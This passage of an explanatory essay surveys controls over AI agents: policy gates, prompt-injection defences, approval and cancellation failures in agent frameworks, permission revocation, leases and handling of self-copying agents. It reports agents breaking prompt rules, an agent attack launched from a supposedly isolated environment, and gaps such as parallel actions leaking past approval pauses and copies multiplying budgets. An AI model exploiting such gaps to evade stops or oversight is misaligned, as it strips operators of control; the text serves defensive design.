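Both cases also broke the principle of *least privilege*, which gives every user and program only the rights the job requires. The principle is hard to follow with agents because their job keeps changing. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy broad enough for every task lets attacks through, while one that fits a single task blocks other tasks.

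### Three demands on the gate

Anderson's panel was concerned about hostile users who had a legitimate account on a shared computer and could run their own programs. Keeping outsiders out is no defence against these users. An AI agent with an account and a command line is in much the same position as they are.

The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The gate is a reference monitor for an agent. Anderson made three demands on the mechanism that does this job:

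- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, the guarantee depends on those programs as well.
- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can grant themselves any right.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates this with being capable of proof.

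The first demand is now better known as *complete mediation*, one of the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. A course page, *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, quotes their wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means every action with outside effects passes through the gate, which was the first assumption of the small proof about w.

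Anderson showed that a system of the time failed all three demands. The Honeywell 635 computer confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but most of its operating system, GCOS III, ran with this check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. Even if GCOS III counted as part of the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had already broken into it in security exercises, so it was not tamper-proof either.

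The third requirement is also a reason not to use an AI model as the gate. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode may review every action and be out of the agent's reach, but nobody can analyse it completely, so it can't support a guarantee. Anthropic's figures do suggest that it can reduce the number of harmful actions.

A reference monitor also assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that nobody can tamper with the building or the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Anderson left these conditions to other measures, so any guarantee about the monitor depends on those measures too.

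### One request, step by step

Suppose the operator has set w to 1 for the day, and the policy lets the agent change the stock table but not the order table. The agent has counted a delivery and is about to set the stock of blue mugs to 40.

| Step | What happens | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent issues a call that names the table, the item and the new quantity | Everything in the call |
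| Lookup | The gate reads the policy, the value of w and any other facts the rules need | Any fact that comes from the agent's own reports, but not the policy or w if they are stored out of its reach |
| Decision | The gate compares the call with the rules and admits or refuses it | Only the call and those facts |
| Log | The gate records the call, the facts and the decision | The wording of the call that goes into the log, but not whether there is an entry |
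| Action | The database tool makes the change, using a password that the agent doesn't have | The effects, through the values in the call |

Other people may control what the agent proposes. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. They argue for authorizing each tool call separately instead of issuing a broad credential at the start. They also say each authorization decision should consider whether the material that prompted the call is allowed to prompt it.

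The lookup is easy to get wrong. Suppose a rule allows large corrections only after the warehouse has confirmed them. If the agent fills in the "confirmed" field itself, a mistaken or dishonest agent can satisfy the rule by writing "yes". The gate has to get the confirmation from the warehouse.

A gate can more easily decide whether to allow a tool call when the call has a fixed form. For example, it can check that the quantity is a whole number below 10,000 and that the table is "stock". If the tool instead accepts any database command or program, the gate has to work out what the input would do, and a short command can hide the actual change in a script it runs.

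### A rule in the prompt and a rule at the gate

The shop could also write "never change the order table" in the agent's instructions. The model chooses its next action based on this sentence, the day's tasks and everything else it has read. It will probably follow the rule most of the time, but Replit's agent broke a rule like this. An attacker can also try to override the rule by *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a supplier's email.

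AgentDojo, a test suite of banking, travel and office tasks, measures how often such attacks succeed. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, 39.9% succeeded against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o, but only 6.8% succeeded against one built on Claude Sonnet 4, so better models help. On another test suite, ASB, 70.3% of attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-4o agent. Shi and colleagues found that three defences that rely on wording were ineffective on ASB: marking off the user's request with delimiters, repeating the task after each tool result, and telling the agent to disregard other instructions.

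If the same rule is enforced at the gate, the gate will refuse the forbidden change every time the agent proposes it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) observe in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that an attacker cannot use text to override such a mechanism's rules, because the rules lie outside what the model reads. But a gate can enforce only what it can determine from the call and the context. It can enforce "Never change the order table" but not "Don't annoy our suppliers", which has to stay in the prompt.

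### Fitting the policy to the task

Shi and colleagues built *Progent* to achieve least privilege by giving the agent a separate policy for each task. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool, with conditions on the arguments. The gate refuses any call that matches a forbid rule or matches no allow rule.

Writing such a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That could give an attacker a way in. To close it, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution, compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P admits. The solver looks for a call in A(P′) that is not in A(P). If there is none, the new policy P′ is no broader than the old one, and Progent adopts it automatically.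 If there is one, P′ needs approval. Between approvals, therefore,

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the next policy is broader and needs approval. Later the agent learns the user's Slack name, and a narrower policy, which needs no approval, allows posts only to that name. Then one of the emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this email fools the model that writes the policies, permission to send mail would broaden the policy, so the approver can refuse it.

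With Progent, only 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks and 3.9% of the ASB attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With other models, task completion stayed level or fell slightly without an attack and rose under attack.

These figures don't test monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. With a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, it was 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer made far fewer decisions than someone who approves every action. But the result depends on the reviewer being vigilant, and most of Anthropic's testers were not.

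*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The first objection applies to any gate, and in Progent it applies above all to the initial policy, which a language model writes and the theorem takes as given. The second is serious if permissions are expanded automatically.

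### Following where the data came from

Whether a call is harmful can depend on where its arguments came from. The shop's agent may need to email customers, but a rule that lets it send email also lets it send the customer list to an attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

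*CaMeL*, a design from 2025, deals with this by separating the plan from the data. It writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's trusted request, so text the agent reads later cannot add steps. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. For the shop, the policy might allow customer data to go only to addresses from the shop's own records. An address from a supplier's email would have a different label, so the interpreter would block the agent from sending the list there.

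The plan has to anticipate what the agent will need, which is difficult when the task is in an email, as in Alice's case. Michael and Roesner say that designs that separate privileges this way are hard to keep flexible while the agent runs. Shi and colleagues, who present a competing system, say that CaMeL affects how well agents complete tasks and requires changes to the agent's internal architecture.

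The interpreter is also part of the trusted base. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features of Python, such as the way programs handle errors and inspect themselves, make the plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It proposes a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions. This applies Anderson's third demand to the plans as well as to the mechanism that checks them.

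### Checking the policy itself

Even a gate that works perfectly will enforce a mistaken policy. Cedar, a language for access policies from Amazon Web Services, makes such mistakes easier to find. Each policy permits or forbids an action by a subject on an object, and can include conditions. Cedar refuses a request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids the request overrides any that permit it (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*).

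Cedar can translate two sets of policies into logic and have a solver look for a request that one set allows and the other denies. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer rewrites the rules of a to-do-list application, meaning only to stop interns from creating lists. The solver finds that the new rules also stop an intern named Aaron from seeing his own lists, which the old rules allowed. On the example policies in the paper, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

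The shop could use the same check on its matrix. The operator adds a policy that forbids the agent from changing r, w, b or s, then checks whether the new set of policies is equivalent to the old one. If it is, the old policies already blocked all of the infinitely many requests the agent could make to change those settings. If it isn't, the solver gives an example of such a request that the old policies would have allowed.

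Cutler and colleagues proved important properties of Cedar's design with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The software that customers run is a separate implementation in another language. Its developers compared it with the Lean model on many random inputs, which gives strong evidence, but not proof, that the two behave the same way.

A valid policy can still behave unexpectedly when a request is missing a fact. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. Suppose the shop permits all writes by the agent and adds a second policy that forbids them when w = 0. If a fault leaves w out of the request, the second policy produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and the write goes through. If the shop instead has only a policy that permits writes when w = 1, Cedar refuses the write after the same fault. Cedar's validator can catch most such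 errors beforehand if someone has declared which facts every request must contain.

Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera used Cedar for AI agents. They started with 88 written rules for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of these rules by hand. A language model translated the rules into Cedar, Cedar's tools checked the translations for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model checked whether they matched the original text. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of agents on MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks, to see which runs the policies would block.

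The policies blocked all 99 runs in which an agent under adversarial instructions tried to write to a record. They also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write while doing the original, benign tasks. A gate that refused every write would have scored slightly higher. The totals imply that, under one of the three conditions, the policies also blocked 94 of the 216 benign runs in which the agent did not try to write, although Mondl and colleagues describe such runs as impossible to block.

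Many of these refusals may have been correct under the 88 rules. The rule that writes need confirmation and the rule that the agent must first restate the patient's details were each violated 416 times. In live use, an agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and then finish the task, but a replay can't show this. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their rules enforced. They did not measure completed tasks, but they warn that developers may switch protection off altogether if it makes an agent useless.

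### Who can change the policy afterwards

Michael and Roesner's survey covers 21 such systems. Eleven specify permissions formally and 12 enforce them deterministically, and the survey's lists show that seven do both. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after first setting it, and two of those allow this only between sessions. Only two systems, Progent and GAAP, combine formal policies, deterministic enforcement and changes during a session.

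An operator who can't change w during a session doesn't control it during that session, however reliably the system enforces the value. The commercial agents generally did better here, with exceptions. Michael and Roesner found no way within Anthropic's Claude Cowork app to withdraw a session's existing access to a folder. They could do so only by using an operating system feature, where a suitable one existed, or by uninstalling the app. Even where a user can withdraw a permission, actions already in progress may finish.

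Michael and Roesner also conclude that no system fully combines formal policies, deterministic enforcement and little work for the user, although they list FORGE under all three. Six systems have no defined threat model. Nearly all the rest are designed to protect against agents that make mistakes or follow injected instructions, and only one covers a dishonest provider. A company worried about a dishonest provider, or about an agent that deliberately looks for gaps, can't assume that the reported protection extends to those cases.

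### Permitted harm and unguarded paths

If the policy allows changes to stock levels, the agent can set every level to zero, one permitted change at a time, leaving customers unable to buy anything. Shi and colleagues give a subtler example, in which an attacker persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several it is allowed to buy. Progent also does not restrict the agent's text, so it would not block a false stock report.

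Limits on totals would help with the stock levels. The shop could allow 50 corrections an hour and require approval beyond that, just as b already limits a day's spending. The gate then needs a running count, which Cedar doesn't store, so another component has to keep the count and supply it with each request. That component becomes part of the trusted base. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulated effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access, along with enforcement while the agent runs. A limit also has to apply to the combined total of all the agents that share it, or ten sub-agents could each make 50 corrections.

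The other weakness is any path that bypasses the gate. One version of Progent sits between the agent and its external tools, so it needs no change to the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues warn that it misses tools built into the agent. A second version covers those too but requires a few code changes. Each new tool can open another path, and Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that had appeared in public repositories by February 2026.

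Isolation from the network is supposed to close such paths, but it can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Analysing the policy doesn't reveal an open path, because a policy covers only requests that reach the gate. The shop has to look for one elsewhere, for example in its network settings, in passwords stored in files the agent can read, and in tokens that staff once issued for another purpose.

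## Making a stop or a withdrawn permission take effect

Even if every path to the outside world leads through the gate, setting r to 0 only changes a stored value. Suppose the operator does this after a mail service has accepted the shop agent's message to 2,000 customers and started sending it. The agent has also started a refund and a price change in parallel, and a sub-agent on another server is booking couriers with a credential that stays valid for four more minutes. Each of these actions continues unless some component checks r, or is notified of the change, before the action takes effect.

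To be in time, a stop must come before the action's *commit point*, after which the tool performing the action can no longer take it back. For an email, this is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) judges every stop at the commit point. Composing the email or asking a gate for permission comes earlier and doesn't count as executing the action. Someone may be able to repair the damage later, for example by refunding a customer, but that is a new action.

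### What a stop should guarantee

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the tool calls a model proposes. Most frameworks let an operator pause a run (one execution of a task) for approval, cancel it, or give it a time limit. Khan set out what these controls would have to guarantee:

- *Approval*: while a run waits for a decision, none of its gated actions executes.
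- *Rejection*: a rejected action never executes.
- *Resumption*: when a run resumes, each action still executes at most once.
- *Cancellation or timeout*: once the caller has seen that the run has stopped, none of its actions executes.

These are safety properties, since a violation of any of them can be detected from a log. They don't require that anyone decide about a paused action or that a cancelled run stop soon. A framework that took an hour to report a cancellation would satisfy the last clause even if its agent kept working for the whole hour.

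No framework formally specifies these clauses. Khan infers them from practitioners' guides, the controls' names and the frameworks' documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing execution of the graph (the whole workflow), not just one branch. Khan leaves the maintainers to say whether a violation is a bug or a deliberate choice, because it misleads the operator either way.

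### Six frameworks without a model

Khan's main tests were small workflows of ordinary functions, with no AI model. Each workflow's only action was to add an entry to a log, so Khan could see exactly when and how often it happened. A model would have added only noise, because the framework schedules actions regardless of what proposed them. "Yes" in the table means Khan found at least one configuration with the failure.

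| Framework | Parallel action executes during an approval pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action executes after cancellation | Action executes after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
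| CrewAI | no approval before execution | not tested | yes | reports the timeout only after the action |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action have the first failure, which Khan calls a *sibling leak*. Suppose that in one step the shop's agent proposes to delete the old price list, which needs approval, and to email the new prices to every customer. The framework runs the two actions in parallel, so the approval pause suspends only the deletion and the email goes out. The operator sees a paused run, notices that the new prices are wrong and rejects the step, but the customers already have the email.

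A faster operator would not help, because in the cases Khan traced, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to anything that could deliver a decision. Khan also tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, which executes its work in rounds. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. A developer can therefore avoid this leak in LangGraph by making every consequential action come after the approval instead of running in parallel with it.

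LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes by running the interrupted step again from the start. An agent that issues a refund and then asks for approval within the same step therefore issues the refund twice. Three other frameworks store completed work and don't repeat it.

Whether a tool can still act after it is cancelled depends on details that an operator can't see. In the Python frameworks where Khan tested a tool in two forms, the form that Python can interrupt stopped cleanly, but the form that ran on a separate worker thread carried on. JavaScript has no way to interrupt even the first form. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids one version of the timeout problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

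Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat actions, but the other failures remained, and its documentation partly acknowledges them. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, but one that didn't report back still acted after the cancellation.

### How often real models trigger the leak

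The leak can occur only when a model proposes several actions at once. Khan wrote ten tasks and counted how often a model issued a consequential call together with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it made the consequential call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. A DeepSeek model never did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the newest models.

Khan connected four live models to LangGraph for the three tasks that produced the most such combinations, and ran each model 300 times. An action executed during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model proposed the parallel combination.

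The experiment's layout affects how to read the 215. Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, whereas the models had proposed a consequential action alongside harmless lookups. If the pause had been directly in front of the consequential action, that action would presumably have waited and only the lookups would have run, as the random workflows suggest. The result therefore confirms that LangGraph doesn't hold parallel branches during a pause, but it is weaker evidence of how often a dangerous action runs without its own approval.

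The leak seems to be rare in ordinary work. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines that other researchers wrote. Of the 71 turns that included a consequential action, none combined it with a lookup. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o issued two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it took any, while Claude never did. This combination is more dangerous because holding one action doesn't hold the others.

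Whether a model issues consequential actions together seems to depend more on the task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not unusual. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks need at least two consequential actions.

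Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, including resumed runs that restarted from the beginning and cancelled runs that ran to completion. None describes an action that executed while someone was deciding about the run. That may be because operators don't notice such actions, but the reports provide no evidence that they occur.

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by Khan, an independent researcher working alone, who also built the repair it proposes. Khan has made the tests and logs available, and the model-free results should be easy to reproduce. The results apply to particular versions of the frameworks, and later releases may fix the problems.

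### A gate that remembers what it decided

If a pause suspends only its own branch while other branches run in parallel, there are only two ways to prevent the leak. The framework can make all consequential branches wait for the decision, which reduces parallelism, or a component that doesn't follow the step's schedule can admit each action individually. That component could be part of the framework, but Khan put it in a separate program, SoundGate, so that one gate works with all six frameworks.

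A short piece of code around each tool sends the gate the action's run, a key that identifies the action, and whether it needs approval. SoundGate then applies the first rule that fits:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released an action with this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
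5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. If a thread survives a cancellation and tries to act later, the first rule applies. The gates described earlier could mostly evaluate a request using the policy and the current settings, but this one also needs a record of its past decisions.

SoundGate holds individual actions and doesn't pause the run. In the price-list example, it holds the email only if the shop has marked emails to customers as needing approval. Otherwise, the email goes out while the deletion waits. So the shop must mark every consequential action, and the mark has to come from the code around the tool, because an agent that could set the mark itself could skip approval.

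"Refund for order 1184" is a good key because it stays the same if the framework repeats the step. If the code creates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect the repetition. If two different refunds share a key, the gate blocks the second, which is inconvenient but visible.

A hold also doesn't stop the agent from reading and planning. While the operator considers a request to set the stock of mugs to 40, customers may buy five of them. If the operator then approves the request, the change will be out of date. Khan leaves this problem to other mechanisms, so a careful design would check the stock again just before making the change.

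### What Khan verified

Khan used several tools because none of them covers the whole gate.

| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, a prover for Rust code | a model of the rules, with one request at a time | all 11 items proved |
| TLC, a model checker | the same rules with requests in every possible order, for up to 4 runs and 3 keys | no violation in 74.8 million states |
| TLAPS, a proof system | the same rules for any number of runs and keys | all 68 proof steps checked |
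| Loom, a tester for parallel code | the real program, in three small tests with two threads | no failures |
| Comparison tests | the real program against the model, over 12 million random operations | no differences |

The two proofs and the model checking apply to a model of the rules, and only tests connect that model to the running program, as with Cedar and its Lean model. Randomised testing found that an early version of the gate released a held action if a tool resubmitted it with the approval mark removed, and that a later approval released it a second time. Model checking then found another error in the handling of late rejections.

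The trusted base includes the Rust compiler and its standard library, the operating system, and the secret that proves a decision came from the operator. It also includes the code around every tool, since the guarantee assumes that every tool call goes through the gate (complete mediation). In LangGraph that code takes 22 lines, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. Khan therefore also tested Linux settings under which a tool can connect only to the gate. With these settings, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. Files and other local channels need further restrictions.

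In the 1,200 live runs, none of the actions that had leaked got past the gate. In 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted over half a minute. A gate that must preserve its decisions through a crash has to save them to disk first, which took about 7 to 11 milliseconds in Khan's load tests. That delay is negligible for an email or a payment. Downtime is a bigger problem, because every action that needs the gate has to wait until it is running again.

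### Withdrawing a permission that others have passed on

Cancelling a run at such a gate stops only the actions that reach the gate under that run's name, and the courier company's booking agent may never use the shop's gate. The booking agent's permission came from the operator, who gave it to the shop's agent. The shop's agent passed part of it to a sub-agent, which used that part to create a credential for the courier company. Revocation, which means withdrawing a permission granted earlier, has to reach the end of this chain.

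Each common mechanism for stopping an agent or withdrawing its permissions covers only part of the agent's work and permissions, according to Zhu and Wang (2026) in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. A2A, a protocol agents use to assign one another tasks, defines cancellation as an attempt, so a confirmation doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Revoking an access token disables that token, but perhaps not other tokens derived from it or jobs that a service has already accepted. Ending the agent's process doesn't show whether its work on other machines has stopped.

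In the main example, an agent has put a message in a queue and reserved something with a provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. All three steps succeed, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

One response is *cascading* withdrawal, which revokes everything that descends from the original permission. If the courier agent also works for the shop's finance department under a separate permission, cascading withdrawal wrongly stops that work too. It can also miss a message already on its way to another company, because the message may not appear in anyone's list of descendants.

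Zhu and Wang propose a more exact condition, *root-scoped quiescence*, where the "root" is the original grant of authority. The condition holds when actions that depend on the withdrawn grant can no longer pass a commit point, and there is a record of every such action that passed one before its service began refusing the grant. Work under other grants may continue.

To reach this condition, the system first makes a *cut*, in which a central ledger retires the grant so that nobody can issue or pass on new permissions under it. Each service then installs a *fence*, a check at its own commit point that refuses anything relying on the retired grant. The fence is needed because credentials and jobs from before the cut still exist. In the paper's tests, an action that was already scheduled went through both after a cancellation and after a cut without a fence. It failed only when the service had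 installed the fence.

The system must then account for messages in transit. Suppose the shop's server reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a booking, and the courier's server reports an empty incoming queue just before the booking arrives. Both reports are true, but the booking is still active. Each message therefore has a unique number, and the accounting is complete only when every message sent before the cut has exactly one recorded outcome.

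For shared work, the ledger records which sets of grants would be sufficient to authorise it. Let A be the operator's grant and B the finance department's. A courier booking that either grant could authorise has the sets {A} and {B}. If A is withdrawn, the booking may continue, but only if the system explicitly moves it to B and checks the authorisation again. A large refund that needs both grants has the single set {A, B}, so withdrawing A stops it. In general, work can continue after A is withdrawn only if at least one sufficient set omits A and every grant in that set is still valid.

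The check can return "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A missing answer never counts as "quiescent", however long the operator waits. If a service offers no way to block old permissions, no reliable expiry and no way to ask about unfinished jobs, the result stays indeterminate, because the operator can't tell from outside whether a job is still waiting. The shop should find out whether a service has any of these features before giving an agent access to it.

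Zhu and Wang prove that a "quiescent" result is correct under nine assumptions, including a complete list of the services and channels that the grant can reach. The protocol produced the expected outcome in all 17 test cases, but these ran on a local test system with dummy actions. It is still unknown whether real providers would install such fences and supply such records. The protocol also doesn't undo anything that passed a commit point before the fence.

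### Leases and heartbeats

A cut has to reach the ledger and a fence has to reach each service, which is impossible when the connection is down. A *lease* avoids this problem because it is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. A *heartbeat* is a regular signal that keeps a permission active, and the permission ends when the signal stops. With either one, the operator can withdraw access by doing nothing, and access also ends if the operator's systems fail.

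Zhu and Wang count a lease's expiry as evidence of a stop only if the clock is trustworthy and there are known limits on clock error and network delays. If the service's clock may run 5 seconds slow, a 15-second lease can last 20 seconds. The lease must also cover whatever the agent derived from it. A job that checks the lease only when it starts can finish long after the lease has expired.

Using credentials to create new ones can undo the benefit of short lifetimes. If every credential lasts 300 seconds, a sub-agent that creates a new one in the last second before its own expires nearly doubles how long its access lasts, and each further credential in the chain adds up to 300 seconds. The simplest remedy is a rule that no credential may expire later than the one used to create it.

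### The worst-case time to stop

An operator can estimate how long an agent might keep acting by adding up the longest time each stage could take. The following figures illustrate this for the shop.

| Stage | Ordinary credentials | Short leases |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the problem | 60 s | 60 s |
| The operator decides to stop the agent | 30 s | 30 s |
| The order reaches the system that issues credentials | 2 s | 2 s |
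| The last credential expires | 300 s | 15 s |
| The longest operation finishes | 45 s | 45 s |
| Total | 437 s | 152 s |

The worst case occurs when the agent renews its credential just before the order arrives, then starts a 45-second operation just before the credential expires. The calculation assumes that services check a credential only at the start of an operation, that they don't check whether it has been revoked, and that no credential outlives the one it came from. Without that last assumption, three further credentials, each issued from the one before and lasting its full 300 seconds, would raise the total from 437 seconds to 1,337.

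Shortening the lease further doesn't help much. Even a lease of zero seconds would leave a delay of 137 seconds, 90 of which are for people to notice and decide. If every service instead checked the current permission at the commit point, the credential's life and the length of the operation would no longer add to the delay, and the last action would commit within 92 seconds. With 15-second leases, an automatic alarm that triggered within a second and stopped the agent without human approval would cut the total to 63 seconds, but every false alarm would stop legitimate work.

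The 60 seconds for noticing a mistake is the least certain figure. Nothing in the technology guarantees that someone will notice within that time. Without that limit, the total time has no upper bound, because an agent can continue indefinitely if nobody notices its mistakes.

The damage an agent does before it is stopped also depends on how fast it can act. An agent that sends ten emails a second could send 4,370 in 437 seconds and 1,520 in 152. If the gate allows only 50 an hour, the time to stop matters much less. The spending limit b also caps losses, however slowly the operator reacts.

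With short leases, even a brief loss of connection can stop legitimate work. If the agent renews a 15-second lease every 5 seconds, an outage of just over 10 seconds can end it. A 300-second credential renewed every 150 seconds lasts through an outage of up to two and a half minutes. The short lease also needs 17,280 renewals a day instead of 576, and if the system that issues leases fails for 15 seconds, every agent that depends on it stops. A shop might therefore use short leases for write access and longer ones for reading, where a few more minutes of access usually do less harm.

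### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Withdrawals and leases must specify which agent they apply to, but software is easy to copy. Suppose the operator withdraws the agent's write access on Tuesday. On Wednesday the agent fails, and an administrator restores Monday's backup, which contains the old permission settings and a stored credential. If the system uses the restored settings, the write permission w returns to 1. Storing w at the gate keeps it at 0, but an outside service may still accept the old credential.

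Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, deal with agents that change their own code, run in several copies or return to earlier versions. Their main principle is that running the same code doesn't give an agent the same authority. Each version that runs is a new *generation* with its own number, a recorded parent and its own permissions. Returning to earlier code therefore creates a new generation that needs fresh authorisation, and money that earlier generations spent still counts as spent.

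The same principle prevents an agent from multiplying its budget. In the paper's example, an agent that may spend 100 units makes two modified copies. Each copy is harmless by itself and stays within the original limit, but together they can spend 200. The proposed rule adds up the whole family:

amount already spent + remaining budgets of all active generations ≤ original grant.

If the first agent has spent 30 of its 100 units, two successors could receive 40 and 30. The first agent loses its permissions in the same step that gives the successors theirs. If this took two steps, a crash in between could leave the first agent and its successors both active.

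The ledger keeps a list of revoked generations, and each generation's identity includes all its ancestors, so revoking one generation withdraws the permission from all its descendants. The gate refuses any action by a generation if it or any of its ancestors is on the list. In symbols, with A(g) for the identifiers of generation g and its ancestors, g may act only if A(g) ∩ Revoked = ∅. Nobody has to find the copies, because even a copy that has been offline for months fails this check when it next tries to act. A descendant that should continue needs a new grant from an independent source.

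The protection covers only actions that go through the check. A copy on someone else's computer can still act if it has a password for a service that doesn't check the ledger. Zhu and Wang assume complete mediation and complete records of ancestry, among other conditions. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, including those involving one modification of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. The prototype doesn't verify who is calling it, so a real deployment would have to add that.

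For the shop, s therefore has to cover more than starting sub-agents, because an agent with s = 0 may still be able to create a successor if it can write to its own backup folder or to the server's start-up scripts.

### When stopping does harm

Safety engineers have long required machines to fail into a predictable safe state, which for a robot arm usually means cutting the power. Khan cites IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, along with standards for road vehicles and industrial robots, and applies the same idea to agents by having the gate refuse when there is doubt. Refusing is a sensible default for an email or a payment, because the shop can send it later.

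It is a worse default when an operation is half finished. Suppose the agent records a transfer of 40 mugs between two warehouses by subtracting them from one and then adding them to the other. If the stop arrives between the two changes, 40 mugs disappear from the records. The shop can prevent this by putting both changes into one database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all and so has a single commit point.

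Actions at different companies can't usually share a transaction. A card payment often has an authorisation, which reserves the money, and a later capture, which takes it. If the operator approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the customer's money stays reserved until someone releases it. SoundGate treats the two as separate actions and leaves other software to release the money.

The shop's agent is in a *safe state* when everything can be left as it is, without growing harm, until a person has time to deal with it. No unfinished change or continuing task may depend on the agent. An agent that balances an electricity network has no such state unless another controller can take over. In Carey and Everitt's terms, a safe state makes caution hold, meaning that the human ends up no worse than neutral after a shutdown.

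Reaching a safe state can require permissions. Once w is 0, the agent can't restore the 40 missing mugs, and giving it back write access for repairs would defeat the purpose of the stop. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work that needs its own authorisation. The shop could give a small conventional program permission only to complete or reverse unfinished transfers. That program should work from the gate's log rather than the agent's account. The program becomes part of the trusted base, and its running time adds to the time the shop takes to reach a safe state.

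Holding an action can also do harm. SoundGate can work with a timer that rejects a held action if nobody decides in time. That suits a refund, which the agent can request again, but if the action is warning customers about a dangerous product, the shop would probably prefer the message to go out if nobody answers. The right default depends on the action, and someone has to choose it beforehand.

The operator also has to choose between letting current operations finish and interrupting them. Letting them finish keeps the records consistent but delays the stop by up to 45 seconds in the calculation above, and it would be a mistake if the current operation is deleting the order table. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, mention an NVIDIA platform that can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if it tries to leave its sandbox. Such a cut-off doesn't depend on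 the agent's cooperation, but it can interrupt an operation at any point. The shop therefore probably needs two controls: an ordinary stop that refuses new operations and lets current ones finish, and an emergency stop that interrupts everything and leaves the repairs to the recovery program.

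## What can be proved about a control guarantee

Gates, fences and leases each deal with one action or one withdrawal at a time. An operator usually also wants to know about the future, for example whether any series of permitted steps could ever give the agent write access. A program can answer such a question in seconds for some systems, but no program can answer it for others, and a small design detail can determine which is the case.

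### Can a right ever reach the wrong party?

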